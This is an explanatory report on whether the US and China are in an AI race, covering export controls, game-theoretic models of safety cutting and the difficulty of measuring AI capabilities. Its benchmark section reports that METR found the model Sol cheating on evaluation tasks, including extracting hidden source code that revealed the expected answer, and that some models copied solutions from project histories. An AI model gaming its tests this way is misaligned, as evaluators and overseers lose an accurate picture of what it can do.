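# How national AI races could escalate, and whether public understanding of AI can restrain them

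## What a national AI race is, and whether there is one

A national AI race is a competition in which states, or companies based in them, speed up their work on artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear a rival will get ahead. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China. Both countries have companies that train large language models, which learn from text to predict and produce language. Most current general-purpose AI is built on these models. Both governments also want AI for national security. Scholars of international relations study the competition because fear of falling behind can lead a government to skimp on safety or overreact to a rival's progress, and either mistake could be very harmful between nuclear powers.

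### The basic terms

An AI race is different from an arms race. In an arms race, rival states increase their military spending or forces abnormally fast and at the same time, because they are competing with each other. The standard examples are the naval build-up of Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. Countries can race to develop AI without such a build-up, since private firms supply most of the money and most uses are civilian.

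The political scientist Robert Jervis described a more general mechanism, the security dilemma, in 1978. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they arm in turn. As an example, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and that the result was more suffering on both sides without a significant advantage for either. He also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who cautions that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may deter an attack. The damage comes from the rival's response, and in some situations a state still does better to arm even though its rival will follow.

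Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict or rivalry. It is deliberate when a government intends it, for instance to force the other side to back down. It is inadvertent when no side intended it, typically because a government ordered a step without realizing that its rival would see it as a grave threat. It is accidental when it begins with an event that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction in an automated weapon.

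Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Some writers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because AI systems could take over AI research and build better successors, which would then do the research faster still (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Sceptics reply that new ideas would still have to go through procurement and production, which would slow things down.

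On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the change as an attempt to fix a branding problem with the American public. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. An "SI chip" in a US regulation is therefore an ordinary AI chip. Foreign readers who do not know that the definition is unchanged could easily mistake a routine document for a claim about machines that outthink people.

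### Three competitions under one name

The phrase "the AI race" conflates competition to build the most capable models, to use AI in the economy and to use it for military purposes. A country can lead in one of these while trailing in another.

A small number of companies compete to build the most capable models, and observers usually measure the gap between them in months. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable, then the most advanced model from the American developer Anthropic, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese developer Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". Chinese developers had for some time been only about six months behind, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Training such models takes enormous computing power, so advanced chips are the scarce resource in this competition.

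Economic use means how widely and profitably firms use AI. People's Daily's *Closer cooperation to unlock AI's potential* (2026) cites the view of Robin Li, the head of the Chinese internet company Baidu, that AI's ultimate value lies in its applications, and notes that many companies have spent heavily on computing without much gain in revenue or profit. In the long run, this contest may matter most for national power. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine and points to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, national product per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by 7 percent in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. But these shifts took generations, and early industrialisation in one country did not stop others from industrialising later, so this history fits poorly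 with the idea of a race with a finishing line.

Armed forces want AI that works reliably under attack, which is not necessarily the model with the best general performance. They are under pressure to hurry because speed matters in combat. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster than humans, even if they decided badly. His question illustrates the security dilemma, because each side may automate more than it would like in order to keep up.

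### Is there a race?

Scharre judged whether the military competition is an arms race by a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In 1979, Wallace put the normal growth of military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. The growth must also occur in at least two countries of roughly comparable strength, and their rivalry, not domestic politics, must drive it. Scharre accepted that the United States and China might be rivals of this kind, but military spending on AI did not meet the test. Bloomberg Government, a research service, counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion.

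That figure is a share of one country's budget in one year, whereas Wallace's test concerns growth in two countries' budgets. It still supports Scharre's conclusion for the time. On a budget of $700 billion, raising annual growth from 5 to 10 percent takes an extra $35 billion. That is seven times the AI spending Bloomberg Government found, so AI spending could have doubled without turning normal growth into an arms race.

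The budgets of 2025 and 2026 are less reassuring. The public figures suggest that general rearmament may be approaching an arms race, although AI is not driving the spending. For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration requested about 13 percent more for national defence, a total of roughly $1 trillion, and China announced a 7.2 percent rise in its 2025 defence budget. After inflation, the American increase is at or near Wallace's line, while the Chinese one is above normal but short of it. AI accounts for little of the American total. The same request listed $13.4 billion, little more than 1 percent, for autonomous systems, a category that includes many drones. China publishes no comparable figure, so nobody outside its government can complete the test for both sides.

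Military budgets are a weaker guide than they were when Scharre wrote. He argued that counting private investment would enlarge the sum but weaken the case for calling it an *arms* race, since most private AI work has nothing to do with weapons. Governments now separate commercial and military AI less sharply. The US Commerce Department restricts computing power for general-purpose models because such models could support military and intelligence work. If a government fears a rival's commercial laboratories, a count of weapons programmes will not reflect that fear. Scharre thought "security dilemma" a better description than "arms race", and he warned that the mere perception of a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

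In the wider sense, an AI race requires only that fear of a rival speeds up the work. There is plenty of public evidence of this in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 measures for winning the race. 1news.az's *Белый дом* reports that the administration restated this aim in the fact sheet on its renaming order. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for steps that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Meta stands to gain from such steps, so his appeal is better evidence of how executives use the idea of a race than of what China is doing.

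The sharpest dispute is over whether China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues, who cite work by him and his co-authors on the American narrative, are more guarded. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they fear that American racing could provoke the Chinese effort it is supposed to forestall.

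Some of the evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view comes from Chinese sources. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Chinese companies have also worked hard to obtain computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that they get nearly a quarter of China's supply by renting chips in foreign data centres and a further fifth from smuggled chips.

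These facts show that Chinese firms want to reach the frontier and that the state wants strength in AI, but not that the state is leading a sprint to superintelligence. One Chinese policy is hard to reconcile with such a sprint. The United States has approved the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the best. China has in effect blocked its import to push companies towards domestic chips, Hindustan Times reports, even while Chinese developers complain of shortages. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle everything within a few years would more likely buy every chip it could get. Blocking imports makes sense for a government preparing for a long competition in which dependence on American suppliers is the greater danger. China could still have a secret programme, and Beijing could change course. But the public record fits a lopsided race in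 which American officials openly try to win, Chinese companies try to catch up, and the Chinese state puts self-reliance and wide use ahead of speed.

### What each government wanted in late 2026

The Trump administration says it wants America to lead in AI, with few international constraints. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted moderate rules for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said an understanding with Xi on human involvement in military decisions would not affect the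 competition for AI supremacy. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The US government competes mainly through export controls, which can require a licence before anyone ships American technology abroad. For years the controls covered shipments of chips and chipmaking machines but not remote access, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will supply significant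 computing power to companies from China or other countries on a restricted list.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, equates this to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The control also covers chips already in place, so operators with Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Separately, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though US-based companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

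The Bureau justifies the rule by arguing that advanced models could aid weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts the recommender systems used by online shops and social media, which it does not consider the same kind of threat. With this exemption, the Bureau is trying to separate economic from military competition, but general-purpose models serve both, so the rule will hold back Chinese companies whose customers are mostly civilian. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already said that its model training will slow down.

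The rule's effect depends on enforcement. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, says in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make it a big shift. But middlemen may find computing power in other countries, and DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have trained strong models with a fraction of the computing power of their American rivals. The controls also give Chinese firms a reason to buy Chinese chips. Analysts in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, from the state-linked Chinese paper Global Times, expect them to do so, although one concedes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time.

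In public, Xi favors cooperation. In July 2026 he announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and in his APEC speech, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he presented AI as an engine of growth and called for an open ecosystem and broad application. This fits the Chinese emphasis on economic use, but it also suits a country that lacks the best chips and would gain from open access to technology. Summit speeches are weak evidence of a government's plans, and its reactions to pressure are better evidence. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within a day of the November rule, and there is a precedent for them. After the United States widened its export restrictions in September 2025, China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, minerals that many industries need. Both governments then shelved their measures in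 a truce.

That exchange stayed within trade, but a similar one over AI could go further. Competition gives each government reason to be suspicious of the other's progress. AI capability is hard to measure from outside, so a government may misjudge its rival's strength or intentions. If it overestimates the threat, it may overreact by deploying AI hastily, widening an embargo or, at worst, attacking the rival's data centers. Overreacting can cause a crisis, in which leaders have little time and may rely on AI systems for warning and advice. Restraint can interrupt this escalation at any point. It can come from agreements between governments, contacts between scientists, or voters and legislators who know enough about AI to question an inflated threat. Public knowledge will not necessarily encourage restraint, since people who learn how powerful AI has become may also demand that their own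 country win the race.

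## How racing raises risk, and what knowing the rival's position does to it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers have used it to work out why rivals might skimp on safety even when an accident would hurt all of them, and whether knowing more about each other would make them safer. The models are simple, and nobody has measured their quantities in a real AI race. They are useful because building one requires researchers to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and conclusions about the effect of knowing more are sensitive to those assumptions.

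### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a model that several later papers build on. Each team has a capability, which measures its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

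A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s and the follower accepts defeat, the follower gets 1 − e whenever the leader's project succeeds, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. The follower can instead overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which makes up for its weaker capability. Its project then succeeds with a probability just below s − D. Overtaking is better for the follower if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore cannot be safer than D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If D is at least as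 large as e, the leader can be completely safe. The paper likewise gives the leader's safety as D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, let the lead be 0.3 and enmity 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the follower stays behind, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To win, it would have to cut its own safety level below 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which would earn it slightly less. Both teams would prefer the leader to win a completely safe race, which would give the leader 1 instead of 0.5 and the follower 0.4 instead of 0.2. But if the leader chose complete safety, the follower would choose a safety level just under 0.7 and win.

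With lower enmity (e = 0.3), the same lead allows the leader to be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

### When the leader misjudges its lead

In the full-information version of the model, teams are always right about each other, but governments often misjudge their rivals. The following cases are this report's own calculations. They keep the paper's rules, with a true lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, except that the leader may be wrong about the size of its lead. The follower knows the true gap and can see how cautious the leader is.

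| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.20 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.30 (correct) | 0.50 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.33 | 0.55 | Follower, at just under 0.25 | about 75% |
| 0.48 | 0.80 | Follower, at just under 0.50 | about 50% |

In the model, a leader that overestimates the threat from its rival and believes its lead is only 0.12 cuts its safety level to 0.2. This adds 30 percentage points of danger and gains the leader nothing, because the rival could not have caught up anyway.

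If the leader instead believes its lead is 0.48, it raises its safety level to 0.8. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.32 if it stays behind and nearly 0.5 if it overtakes, so it overtakes. The chance of disaster is about the same as with correct beliefs, but the leader loses the race. A smaller overestimate is more dangerous. If the leader believes its lead is 0.33, it is only slightly too cautious, and the follower has to cut its own safety to just under 0.25 to overtake. With overestimates beyond 0.48, disaster is less likely than with correct beliefs, because the follower can overtake without taking many risks. Overestimating the lead can therefore endanger everyone or mainly hurt the leader, depending on the size of the error. Exaggerating the rival's strength makes disaster more likely whenever the leader had any safety to give up.

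### Why more information can mean more danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Complete ignorance was always the safest. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has no particular reason to gamble, so all teams choose the same safety level. Rivals therefore may not reduce risk by telling each other how capable they are, even though the examples above might suggest it.

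Teams that know only their own capability take big risks when they are weak. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so a dangerous outcome requires two weak teams. When capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever the rival is close behind, even if both are strong. If capabilities vary widely, close races are more common than races between two weak teams. In the paper's model, capabilities range from zero to µ. As µ grows, skill matters more relative to cutting corners, and the race becomes safer. With two teams, once µ is large, the danger shrinks in proportion to 1/µ² when capabilities are private but only 1/µ when they are public.

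The paper's abstract states without qualification that knowing more increases the danger, but the formulas contain an exception, noted later in the paper. With enmity of 0.6 and µ = 1, making capabilities public lowers the chance of disaster from 58 percent, when each team knows only its own capability, to 48 percent. At µ = 2, disclosure raises the chance from 21 to 27 percent. If teams don't know even their own capabilities, the chance at the same enmity is 17 percent for µ = 1 and zero for µ = 2. At the maximum enmity of 1, disclosure never lowers the risk.

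The model gives some support to secrecy between close and hostile rivals, but none to misinforming governments by exaggerating a threat. A team that does not know its rival's capability still knows the range of possibilities and weighs them correctly, so it is uncertain but not biased. A government that has convinced itself of a threat that does not exist is biased, more like the leader who thinks its lead is 0.12.

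### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. In their model, two states draw capabilities independently from the same range, and each can give up performance for safety one for one. A higher score only improves a state's odds. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

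exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 a coin toss decides the winner, and as m becomes very large the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' race.

The effect of disclosure depends on m. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private when m was below 6, and more dangerous when m was above 6. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time, and one whose score is 0.3 higher wins about 86 percent of the time. Disclosure can therefore become harmful even while luck still plays a considerable part in who wins.

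Disclosing rivals' capabilities can lower or raise risk. A state that learns it is hopelessly behind takes fewer risks because it has little reason left to gamble. States that learn they are close cut safety, by an amount that depends on how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. If a small advantage almost guarantees victory, both cut a lot. As luck plays a larger part in the outcome, cutting corners improves the odds less, and close rivals quickly become more careful. States that do not know their rival's capability also become more careful, but more slowly.

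The paper proves that ignorance of one's own capability is always at least as safe as private knowledge, and that the ranking of private and public knowledge depends on m. The crossing point at 6 applies only to one set of numbers. Disclosure raises risk only when the rivals are bitter enemies, their possible capabilities vary widely, and a small lead is likely to settle the race. Otherwise, it tends to reduce risk.

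Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In the 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to private information, since Soviet boasts came without proof. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show states speeding up, which is only half of what the model predicts, but contain little evidence about how much safety anyone gave up. The missile case also involved false information as well as hidden information, and the model does not cover deception.

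The atomic bomb better illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and secrecy and spending rose sharply. In 1945 the physicists went ahead with the first test, although some still worried about Edward Teller's early calculation that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

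It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Rendall and colleagues say the dominant method of the past decade turns more data and computing power into steadily better performance. That predictability suggests the race is highly decisive, at least for whoever has the most chips. But Chinese developers have come close to the frontier with far less computing power, so resources do not fully determine who leads.

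A state that wrongly believes a small lead is decisive will cut back on safety for no benefit, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about rapid and certain progress. Their example was the excitement about large language models in 2023, when experts they cited still thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time left until AGI have since shortened quickly. The warning remains reasonable, but the example shows that people cannot always tell hype from a good forecast at the time.

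### The frustrated runner-up

In both of these models, close rivals with full knowledge of each other create danger. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe reach a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where states can also wait until they understand a technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will cut corners in the hope of getting ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

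If the model is right, export controls that hold a hostile rival just far enough behind to make it desperate could be more dangerous than letting it catch up. Holding it very far behind would be safer, though Chinese progress suggests that the United States may not be able to do that. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution*, models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for weapons. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals.

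### Knowing what a rival is doing

A government may know how capable its rival is without knowing whether that rival is racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, concerns the second kind of knowledge. In its model, each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

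Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the gain is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other's choice.

For example, suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 2, and two restrained countries expect 6 each. If c is 1, a country that breaks away expects 7, so restraint collapses. If c is 3, it expects only 5 and has no reason to break away.

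The argument over whether to race is largely about which of these games the United States and China are playing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but reject it, because they think its supporters understate the danger and may overstate the prize. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint if each can rely on the other. They add that if superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, racing for it is also extremely dangerous, since it could provoke a great-power war or end with nobody in control of the technology. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the prize as enormous without also raising their estimate of the danger, but it is weaker against someone who expects the technology to be both powerful and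 fairly easy to control.

Even in the coordination game, fear can start a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. The rival has already created the danger, and joining in restores an even chance of winning. This assumes that a second racer adds no risk, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list as one they could change. In the example above, if the second racer added more than 2 to the cost, a country would do better to stay at the baseline pace even if its rival raced.

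In a version with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn returns from their AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain when both sides think AGI is far off, because they then care more about those earlier returns. With c = 1 in the example, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint needs to return only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to return 1 more. It is doubtful that restraint brings any extra return, since a company that releases a better model sooner will usually earn more.

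Countries in a repeated game can also punish a rival that breaks an understanding, but only if they find out, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Learning that a rival is keeping to a safe pace removes a reason to cut safety. The earlier finding that disclosure can be dangerous applies to information about capability, since a country may cut safety when it learns that a rival is nearly as capable. An inspector who checks what a laboratory is doing will probably also learn how good its systems are, so governments may find it hard to get the benefit of verification without the risk.

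### Models from 2026

Philip Root, also writing for RAND, is more pessimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents, in several stages, a game between the United States and China. In this game, cooperation produces the most growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as does the option of striking first to stop a rival's breakthrough. Root finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds dangers to both countries that accumulate over time.

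*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of capability, so the countries reduce safety to the lowest viable level. But the formula leaves out the harm a disaster would do. A country that maximised it would cut safety to the minimum even without a rival, so we can learn little about rivalry from this result. The model does describe how officials might behave if they felt an urgent need to avoid defeat but didn't consider accidents their responsibility.

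*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity in the earlier models. A moratorium has a safety level of 1, and racing has a safety level of 0.85. If those numbers are the chances of avoiding disaster, racing can earn a country at most 0.85. Even a country certain to come second would then prefer a moratorium if W were below 0.15. For a larger W, the choice depends on how much racing improves the country's odds of winning.

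*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) treats information more realistically than earlier models, which made capability either permanently public or permanently hidden. In its model, rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. Similarly, in the real race, a government sees its rival's released products and has to guess what is still in the laboratory.

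### How well the assumptions fit

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. The RAND researchers assume that governments steer their countries' laboratories, but American companies also race each other, and each sets its safety level partly in response to domestic competitors. Adding competitors can greatly increase the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with no information, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.6, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 17 to 67 percent. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave the race between American companies in place unless it also bound them.

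Internal momentum can also keep governments taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If rivalry alone had driven the risk-taking, it should have stopped at that point.

The assumption of a single prize is even more doubtful. As the previous section explained, countries compete to build models, use them in the economy and apply them in war, and the second country to develop a technology can often still benefit from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first AGI would allow its owner to dominate everyone else. If it would not, less depends on winning (e in one model, A − B in another and W in a third are all smaller), and there is less reason to cut safety. The RAND team even allows that coming second might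 be better, if latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes. A government's choice depends on how much it believes it would lose by coming second, so claims about a decisive lead affect the race even when they are wrong.

When two countries both test and deploy powerful AI, either can cause a disaster, although in most of these races only the winner's system is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser can also cause a disaster, each side invests less in safety, because it bears a larger share of the burden of its own caution than of the benefits. In their no-information case with enmity of 0.9, both sides' safety falls by 45 percent when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, unless it was already at the maximum.

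Safety can also be an advantage in a race. An army gains little from a weapon it cannot rely on, and an accident could provoke a public backlash that slows the country that rushed. Where reliability helps a country win, competition can improve safety. But this applies mostly to failures that customers and commanders notice. A rare catastrophic failure may never show up in ordinary use, so competition gives a company little reason to prevent it. Better safety techniques can also backfire. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states sometimes respond to them by deploying riskier versions of the technology than they would otherwise use.

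Finally, the players in these models generally agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real governments do not. In the RAND model, a government that thinks c is 1 will race under conditions where one that thinks c is 3 would hold back, even if both know their rival's exact position. Convincing only one government of the danger is not enough, because the other would still accelerate, giving the first a reason to follow.

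## Why AI capabilities are hard to judge

Governments have only estimates of a rival's AI capabilities, not the exact figures that game theorists assume. They base these estimates on the rival's resources, tests of its released models and guesses about the rest. An error in any of these can carry through to the estimate.

### Resources are easier to see than capability

Satellites can photograph missile silos, shipyards and data centers, but not the software inside the data centers. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power and go to war, each expecting to win. Covert cyberattacks make this worse, because a government may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems.

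Analysts who cannot observe AI capabilities directly often count the resources that go into them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that Americans regularly mistake Chinese resources for Chinese capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some commentators conclude that it will win the race. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and Chinese developers lack advanced chips. Commentators also point to well-known researchers who have moved back to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian adds that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

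Qian asks whether China could overtake the United States if American companies slowed down temporarily. Electricity could matter more over a longer period, because better Chinese chips would let developers use it.

### One model, many scores

When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, usually with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and controls what it can remember and do.

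ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of simple games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. The organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different results for the same model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On a low reasoning setting, its scores fell to 17.5 percent with the standard harness and 98 percent with the other one.

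Both results are correct. The standard harness runs every company's model under the same conditions, so it is better for ranking the models. A government that wants to know what a rival could do with a model should pay more attention to the higher score, because the rival would use the best software it had.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. After Astra's release, many news reports set its 99.9 percent beside the 7.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score, unlike Astra's, came from the standard harness, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both, the jump was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)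 had already reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, so anyone who relied on the lower figure would have underestimated Sol.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

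METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated cheating. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the attempts that involved cheating (with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

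How to count a model's cheating on a test depends on what the estimate is for. An employer who needs working software would count it as failure. An intelligence agency worried about cyberattacks might count it as evidence of capability, since a model that finds and exploits flaws in its test environment has shown a skill that attackers use.

### Faulty tests

Some benchmarks are flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company was abandoning a popular coding test because of contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*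 reports that some tasks were too vague or too strict, and that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

If no honest answer could pass the broken tasks, a flawless programmer would score about 70 percent on SWE-bench Pro. A model that scored 65 percent would be close to perfect, and one that scored 85 percent would probably have copied or memorised answers. Someone who did not know about the broken tasks would rank the second model well above the first.

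A test can also be free of mistakes and still fail to measure the ability it is named after, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. A test of "reasoning", for example, may largely measure whether a model has seen similar puzzles before. In *Measuring what matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences with the help of 29 experts. They found recurring weaknesses in what the benchmarks set out to measure, the choice of tasks and the scoring, which undermined the conclusions researchers drew. The review covered published academic benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence about the private tests that governments and companies build.

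### What outsiders cannot test

Comparisons of released models leave out any that each country's laboratories are holding back, so the true gap between countries could be wider or narrower than the measured one.

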